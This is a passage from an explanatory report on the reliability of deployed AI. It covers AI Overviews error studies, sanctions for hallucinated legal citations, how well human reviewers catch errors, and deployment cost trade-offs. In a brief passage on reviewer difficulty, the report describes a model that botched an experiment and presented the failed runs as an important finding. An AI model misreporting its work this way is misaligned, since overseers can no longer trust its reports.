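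1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

The real gain is smaller because the small model also takes time to run, and the computers do extra work on proposals that the large model rejects. Another method, quantization, stores the model's numerical settings with fewer digits. This saves time and memory but can make the model slightly less accurate.

Better chips and software avoid most of these compromises. Pichai reported in April 2026 that Google had reduced the cost of its core AI responses in Search by more than 30% since upgrading to Gemini 3. Google could spend the savings on checking answers or producing more of them.

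### Google's slow start

Google announced a conversational language model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not put it into its search engine. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, CNBC reported that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, had told employees the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement included a Bard output that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had photographed one in 2004 with a telescope in Chile. After Reuters reported the error, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors were also worried about Microsoft's new AI search, so the error may not explain the whole fall. The error still showed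 why a company with a large search business might be more cautious than a startup.

Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within days people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One overview recommended eating rocks, and another suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google's explanation, *AI Overviews*, attributed the first to a "data void", meaning that hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat. However, a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum. Google added that many other screenshots were fake.

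Google argued that its AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate as other language models do, because they show only information backed by top search results. That partly addresses the worry about invented facts, but the answer that recommended eating rocks did have a source, so software that checks whether a source supports an answer would have approved it.

Google made more than a dozen changes, including limiting the use of satire and forum posts and no longer showing overviews for some kinds of question. It also reported policy violations, such as harmful or obscene content, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced overviews. That figure leaves out factual errors that break no content policy, such as a wrong museum date, so it doesn't measure how often overviews were wrong.

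Overviews have since become much more common. In July 2026, the web analytics firm Similarweb found them on about 43% of queries and its competitor Semrush on 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable. A year earlier, the figure was between 13% and 20%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found them on only 13.7% of trending searches in March and April 2026, but on 64.7% of those worded as questions. Overviews were less common on politically sensitive topics.

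### How often overviews are wrong

Press coverage of the Munich judgment against Google, such as *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026), mentioned a recent study of errors and unsupported facts in AI Overviews. The best-known such study is one Oumi did for the *New York Times*. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February, with Gemini 3.

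Oumi used one language model to compare each overview with the known answer and another to check whether the linked sources supported every claim. The results were much worse when overviews had to pass both checks. Webb reports that only 39% of the 1,609 overviews Oumi could fully assess in February were correct and completely supported.

The newspaper also reported that the share of correct answers with incomplete support had risen from 37% to 56%. Webb's breakdown, however, gives those percentages as shares of all overviews, right or wrong, for 158 questions that Oumi could assess both times. By that breakdown, the share among correct answers alone rose from about 42% to 60%. The trend is probably real, but 158 questions is a small sample.

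Google replied that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. The errors probably make little difference, since Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google prefers are within about three percentage points of each other. The mismatch with real searches is more serious. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so ordinary searches should produce fewer errors. It adds that nobody tested whether people would have found better answers through ordinary links. Oumi has its own commercial interest, since it sells tools for building models like the one it used to check the sources.

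Two later studies used more realistic questions. Xu and colleagues divided overviews for trending searches into 98,020 claims. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026.

| | Webb | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Hard factual questions | Trending searches | Detailed health questions |
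| Date | February 2026 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claims without support in the cited pages | 33% | 11% | 43% of claims with a citation |

Part of the difference probably comes from the method. Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links highlighted, while Xu and colleagues retrieved the cited pages, so a claim supported elsewhere on a page could fail Oumi's test and pass theirs. Of the 11% in the trending searches, 4.1 percentage points were claims that conflicted with their source. The other 7 points were claims that the retrieved text of the sources did not address.

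The health results are the most worrying. Google tightened its rules on health overviews in 2024, but Agnoli and colleagues still got an overview for 96.4% of their questions. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews were more likely to cite no sources for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

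Agnoli and colleagues then had an older OpenAI model grade the overviews against checklists written by doctors. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, since they often left out steps or warning signs. Where a checklist named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made that claim. The questions came from a test that OpenAI designed for chatbots and had a median length of 31 words, so these figures don't measure how the overviews perform on short searches like "cold symptoms".

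Better-supported overviews were not more accurate in this study. A source can be wrong, and a true statement can lack a citation.

Users seldom check the AI overviews shown in search results. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary links by 38% without making people more satisfied with their searches. People can also plant errors in the answers. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post naming himself the winner of an invented hot-dog-eating championship, and a day later Google's answer listed him first among tech journalists who compete in such contests.

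Chatbots' answers about news had similar problems. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an assessment of more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as outdated or invented details, in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The answers came from free chatbots in mid-2025, not from AI Overviews, so they are a poor guide to today's search results.

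### From a percentage to a number of answers

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, a figure that Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traces to the company's internal data from January 2025. If 43% of searches show an overview and 9% of those are wrong, the number of wrong overviews is

5 trillion × 0.43 × 0.09 ≈ 194 billion a year

or about 530 million a day. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives an upper figure of 225 billion a year, which is what the same calculation produces if half of all searches show an overview.

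Both figures are estimates. The 9% error rate comes from unusually hard questions, and the number of searches is older than the other two inputs. If only 1% of overviews were wrong, there would be about 22 billion wrong overviews a year. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, as in the trending sample, and 9% were wrong, there would be about 62 billion.

Most of these errors would never lead to a claim. For example, one overview in Oumi's test gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, a mistake very unlikely to cost anyone money. But there are so many errors that even if a very small share were harmful, many people would be affected. If one wrong overview in a million cost somebody $1,000, the lowest of these estimates would still mean about 22,000 losses a year, totaling $22 million.

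### Why Alexa and Siri took longer

A search engine can show its links while an overview is still loading, and a user who distrusts the overview can scroll past it. A voice assistant normally gives one spoken answer, and the user waits in silence for it. The assistant also has to recognise the user's speech and turn its reply into sound, which both add to the delay. In conversation, people typically leave only about a fifth of a second between turns, so even a 2-second pause is noticeable.

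Voice assistants carry out requests as well as answering questions. The older Alexa matched a request such as "turn off the kitchen lights" to a fixed command, which was inflexible but fast and predictable. A language model can handle a much wider range of requests, but it has to choose the right device and command every time. If a task takes five steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole task works about 77% of the time.

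Amazon demonstrated a generative version of Alexa in September 2023, but the first customers did not get it until early 2025. Rohit Prasad, who led the company's work on general AI, told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that hallucinations had to be "close to zero". He also named response speed and reliability as problems still to solve. Amazon announced the new assistant, Alexa+, the following month. It chooses among several models, including Amazon's own and Anthropic's, depending on the task. In February 2026 Amazon made it available to everyone in the United States.

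In June 2024 Apple showed a more capable Siri that was supposed to find information in a user's messages and emails and carry out tasks across apps. In March 2025 Apple announced that this would take longer than it had thought. Bloomberg reported that the features had worked only between two-thirds and 80% of the time in internal tests. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later explained the delay by saying that the first version worked but was not reliable enough, and that the company had decided to rebuild it on a different architecture.

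Even though Apple had delayed the features, customers sued it for false advertising in March 2025 because it had already advertised them to sell new iPhones. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini, including those behind a more personal Siri promised for that year.

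## High-stakes work: human checking and the decision to deploy

Apple delayed its new Siri after internal tests in which some features reportedly failed at least a fifth of the time. A business that wants to use a hosted model also has to decide how reliable it must be for the task, since an 80% success rate is fine for some tasks and 99.9% is too low for others.

### What makes a task high-stakes

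A task is high-stakes if a wrong answer could cause a large, irreversible loss and would be hard to spot in time. The industry is a poor guide to whether a task meets this test. A hospital can safely let a model draft a parking notice, but if a bakery's assistant wrongly tells a customer with a nut allergy that a cake contains no nuts, the customer could die within the hour. Anthropic's usage policy singles out fields such as law, healthcare and insurance, which makes the rule easier to apply but leaves out cases like the bakery's.

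Whether an error can be undone can matter more than how much money is at stake. If a dealership's assistant misquotes the price of a $60,000 car, a salesperson can correct it before anyone pays. If a lawyer relies on the wrong deadline for a $60,000 claim, her client may permanently lose the right to sue.

Errors also differ in how hard they are to find. Anyone can check in a couple of minutes whether a court case exists, but checking whether a model has overlooked a more recent ruling means redoing much of the research. The flood answer was bad on all three counts, since the loss was large, nobody could buy cover after the river rose, and the customer had to understand an exclusion to notice the mistake.

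### A test for deployment

A business should deploy a model if the benefit exceeds the cost of checking plus the expected cost of the errors that get through. For a service that gives N answers a month, that means

N × b > N × c + N × w × (1 − d) × a × L

where b is the benefit per answer, c is the cost of checking one, w is the share of answers that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong answers that checkers catch. Of the wrong answers that remain, a is the share that somebody acts on, and L is the average loss when that happens.

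Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 unchecked answers a month, 2% are wrong, and people act on 5% of the wrong ones, causing 100 losses a month. These cost $20,000 a month if the average loss is $200, and $5 million if it is $50,000. If every answer saves $5 of staff time, the benefit is $500,000 a month, so the business should deploy the assistant only if the average loss is below $5,000.

The 5% is the hardest number to estimate. A business can measure its error rate by reading a sample of answers, but it rarely sees what customers do afterwards. It will also be tempted to count only the losses it expects to pay for. The flood customer might be unable to prove negligence and bear the $39,500 loss herself, and a business that leaves out such losses will deploy too readily.

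Suppose an employee checks every answer, which takes three minutes and costs $2, for a total of $200,000 a month. If each loss is $200, checking wastes money, because even perfect checking would prevent only $20,000 in losses a month. If each loss is $50,000, checking makes the assistant worth deploying only if employees catch more than 94% of the wrong answers.

The business also needs to compare the assistant's errors with those of the staff it would replace. If staff would get 1% of the same questions wrong, and customers would act on those errors just as often, the business already causes losses of $10,000 or $2.5 million a month, and the assistant would cause the same amount. If staff would get 3% wrong, keeping the assistant off the website is the riskier choice. But an assistant that gets the flood exclusion wrong can mislead everyone who asks about it, whereas an employee who makes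 the same mistake misleads only the customers she speaks to.

### When the average misleads

The average loss doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A hundred losses of $200 each month total $20,000, which is also the average monthly loss from a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of losing $20 million. A company with $5 million in the bank could easily absorb the small losses, but the risk of losing $20 million gives it a 1.2% chance of bankruptcy each year and about an 11% chance over ten years.

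So a deployer also needs to ask whether it could survive the worst plausible month. Insurance can help if the policy covers the error and the limit is high enough. Otherwise the business has to reduce how much it could lose, for example by letting an agent approve refunds only up to $500. It can't estimate the worst month from the hundred small losses, because a system can be very accurate on ordinary questions and still fail badly on a rare one.

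### The professional who signs

Lawyers, auditors and doctors have a further reason for care because they are personally accountable for their work. An American lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. She can't delegate that duty to a program or a trainee.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, lists at least six decisions cited by the passenger's lawyers that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline and the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers at first defended them and filed purported copies, also generated by ChatGPT. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished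 them largely because they had defended the decisions after being questioned.

The High Court in England considered two similar cases together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases against a London council in a housing dispute. In the other, a claim for £89.4 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done that research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or are relying on someone else's. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

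Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer who keeps the database, had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The legal software company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 United States cases among the 2,184 he had listed in October. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

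The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The number fell even though lawyers' use of AI seems to be growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the latest figures may rise as decisions come to light, and the database includes only errors that a court noticed.

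Some of those errors still reach large disputes. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a £16 million case between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI tool had invented. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools in at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, including this one.

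Consultants answer to clients rather than courts. In 2025 the Australian government published a report that it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report examined the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who fail to attend appointments or meet other obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent publications and included a made-up quotation from a judge. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a hosted OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee, about A$98,000. The government said that the report's recommendations had not changed, which may explain why Deloitte kept more than three-quarters of the money.

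### Why the user has usually paid

In all these cases, the person or firm that used the model paid, rather than the provider. One reason is that a court can fine the lawyer in front of it without deciding anything about how OpenAI trained its model. The lawyer could sue OpenAI to recover the $5,000 fine, but the lawsuit would cost far more than that, and if the contract capped damages at twelve months' fees, a lawyer with a $20-a-month subscription could recover at most $240.

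There is also a good argument for this result, because a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, often with a free database, and so can prevent the loss more cheaply than the provider can. Steep objects that professionals are taking on liability for errors they may not be equipped to detect. This objection is weak when applied to fines for invented cases, but strong where a competent person could check carefully and still miss the mistake.

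Courts sometimes penalise individuals even when their employer has taken precautions. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a document with quotations that did not exist. The firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The judge made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm.

The other side in the lawsuit also loses time and money looking for cases that don't exist. Some courts make the responsible lawyer cover those costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' legal costs. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) mentions a much lighter penalty, a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course,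 in a case where the judge still granted part of the lawyer's request.

### How well people catch errors

The usual remedy is to have a person check the output. In *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face*, Misra (2026) says human oversight is often the answer for financial advisers. Experiments with doctors suggest that human checking works much less well than businesses assume.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 American primary care doctors a set of 18 simulated patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. More than a third of the faulty drafts were sent unchanged. If reviewers at the business with $50,000 losses did no better, they would reduce its losses from $5 million a month to about $3.3 million, and the business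 would also have to pay them.

Training may not solve this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice.

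Both experiments were small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. But errors were common, which should have made them easier to catch. People searching for something, such as a weapon in airport luggage, tend to miss it more often when it is rare. A reviewer who has approved 200 good drafts in a row is probably less alert than a doctor in an experiment where more than a fifth of the drafts are wrong.

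Better models also make errors that are harder for reviewers to find. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest models' weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. For example, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Every number in such a report could be accurate, so to spot the mistake, a reviewer would have to ask why so many runs had failed.

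The lawyer in Brinsa's example had a much easier task, because somebody had told him which quotations were false. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

Steep accepts using AI in critical work only if reviewers have the time and expertise to catch its errors. He worries that they will lose that expertise by relying on AI, and some evidence from medicine supports this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised and the software was not a language model, so the result supports his worry but does not prove it.

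Using a second model as the reviewer is cheaper, but both models may miss the same errors. In Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, models preferred their own work to better work by people.

A business can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. The insurer could put 100 drafts with known errors into its reviewers' queue each month and intercept any they approve before it reaches a customer. If reviewers catch 40, the insurer can set d to about 0.4 in the deployment test instead of assuming it is 1.

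### When checking costs more than the work

Even reliable review can cost more than it saves. Suppose a person needs time T to do a task herself. If she uses a model, she spends time C checking its draft. With probability p the draft is good enough, and otherwise she throws it away and does the task from the beginning. The model saves time only if

C + (1 − p) × T < T

which simplifies to C < p × T. If a memo takes an hour to write and half of the drafts are usable, checking has to take less than 30 minutes. For a memo that summarises a 200-page contract, it may well take longer, because the only way to be sure that nothing important is missing is to read the contract.

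The Remote Labor Index gives a rough estimate of p for demanding work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes it as a set of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, on which human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best model's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. At 16.1%, checking would have to take less than about a sixth of the time needed to do the project by hand for the model to save time. The real threshold is less strict, because people can often repair a bad draft.

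People are also poor judges of whether they are saving time. In 2025 the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in software they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR said in February 2026 that newer tools probably did speed programmers up, but that the effect was hard to measure because many no longer wanted to work without AI. The slowdown is therefore out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason for a business to time the work, including the checking.

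### Wariness and adoption together

Businesses keep adopting AI even though many report errors. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its work. Nearly a third reported harmful consequences from inaccurate output, more than for any other risk. The survey did not establish how serious those consequences were, and they could include minor ones such as having to correct a few slides.

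A survey of 975 senior executives by the accounting firm EY, also from 2025, found that almost all of their companies had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% had lost more than $1 million. But the most common causes were breaches of regulations, setbacks to environmental goals and biased output, so these figures are weak evidence about losses from false answers. EY sells advice on managing such risks.

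Companies are also warning investors about AI more often. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material risk from AI in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The risk they cited most often was damage to their reputation. These disclosures are weak evidence that companies are holding back from using AI, because a warning is easy to add to an annual report and helps defend the company if investors sue.

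The picture is clearer for brokerage firms because their regulator asks what they use. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, includes a section on generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Existing rules on supervision, record-keeping and communication with customers apply to a model as they do to any other tool, and the report creates no new duties. FINRA suggests that firms test accuracy before deployment, store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check the results regularly. The insurer in the flood case would need those records to find out in November why its assistant gave a wrong answer in March.

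The most common use among these firms was summarising documents and extracting information from them, and they were concentrating on internal work. That fits the deployment test, because an employee can compare a summary with the original before a customer relies on it. But employees will do this only if they have time, and omissions are the hardest problems to notice.

A year later, 25% of firms had told FINRA that they used generative AI, twice the earlier share (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA now suggests that firms block AI agents from systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, keep detailed logs, and establish clear authority to shut an agent down. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that firms that give investment advice are using AI more than ever, but their written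 policies have not kept pace and few have clear rules on human oversight.

### Four different reasons to hold back

A business may hesitate to use a model for reasons other than fear of lawsuits, and asking what would change its mind helps to identify them. If it would go ahead once the provider agreed to pay for every error, the obstacle is liability. If it would still refuse because customers would leave after a few bad answers, the obstacle is performance. A hospital that would refuse even a perfect model because patients' records are not allowed to leave its own computers is worried about privacy. Cost is the obstacle when a model charges $6 for a job that a person does equally well for $5.

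Performance alone can explain much of the caution. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own work, where a bad result would embarrass it but seldom lead to a lawsuit. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, held in October 2026. Six models each had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, such as designing a chart or planning research, with no help and about as much background as a new employee would get. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

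In November the group repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A business that chooses a model by its benchmark scores could therefore pick the wrong one for its work. The test covers one small organisation with demanding standards, and many businesses would accept less. Epoch now partly automates one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt and a person can see at a glance if it hasn't.

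Privacy and cost need different remedies. ThirdEye Data, a consultancy, wrote that Anthropic kept all traffic to Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the model, for 30 days, even for companies that previously had zero-retention agreements. The consultancy wanted a legal review before using the model for clients in regulated industries. A higher liability cap would not have resolved that concern. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. A business can use a cheaper model for those tasks if it is accurate enough.

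### Limits on what the model may do

A business usually has options between deploying a model for everything and not deploying it at all. Suppose 2,000 of the insurer's 100,000 monthly questions are about exclusions, and acting on a wrong answer to one of these costs $50,000. The rest are routine, and acting on a wrong answer costs $200. As before, the assistant gets 2% of answers wrong, people act on 5% of those wrong answers, and each answer from the assistant saves $5. Staff get 1% of answers wrong. The table compares five arrangements, in thousands of dollars a month.

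| Arrangement | Savings | Cost of checking | Expected losses | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers everything | 500 | 0 | 120 | 380 |
| The assistant only drafts, and staff check every answer but catch a third of the errors | 500 | 200 | 80 | 220 |
| Staff answer the questions about exclusions | 490 | 0 | 70 | 420 |
| The assistant shows the relevant policy clause, word for word, for exclusions | 500 | 0 | 20 | 480 |
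| The assistant abstains on 10% of all questions, which halves its errors, and staff answer those | 450 | 0 | 66 | 384 |

Using the model only to write drafts does worst here, although it looks the most cautious, because most of the money goes to checking routine answers. It also rules out instant replies. It makes more sense for a small number of important documents, such as a law firm's court filings.

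Fixed text does best because it replaces the model's wording where a mistake is expensive. The table slightly overstates its advantage because it is based on the assumptions that the software always recognises a question about exclusions and finds the right clause, and that customers understand what they read. The software could miss a question such as "Am I covered if the river gets in?", which does not contain the word "exclusion". The insurer would have to test its software on many such questions and treat doubtful ones as risky.

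Abstention helps with risky questions that nobody thought to list. It gains little in this example because the assistant abstains equally often whether a wrong answer would be cheap or costly. The result would improve if the scoring rule for wrong answers set a higher confidence threshold for questions where errors are costly.

Staged release means giving a new system, or a new version of the model, to a few customers before everyone else. Suppose an update makes 20% of the answers about exclusions wrong, and the insurer's expected losses would be $1 million a month if every customer got it at once. Releasing it to 5% of customers first reduces those losses to $50,000 a month, and the insurer can go back to the old version. This protects the insurer only if it notices the problem in time. Customers who got a wrong answer about floods in March won't complain until there is a flood in November,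 so someone has to compare the answers with the policies during the trial.
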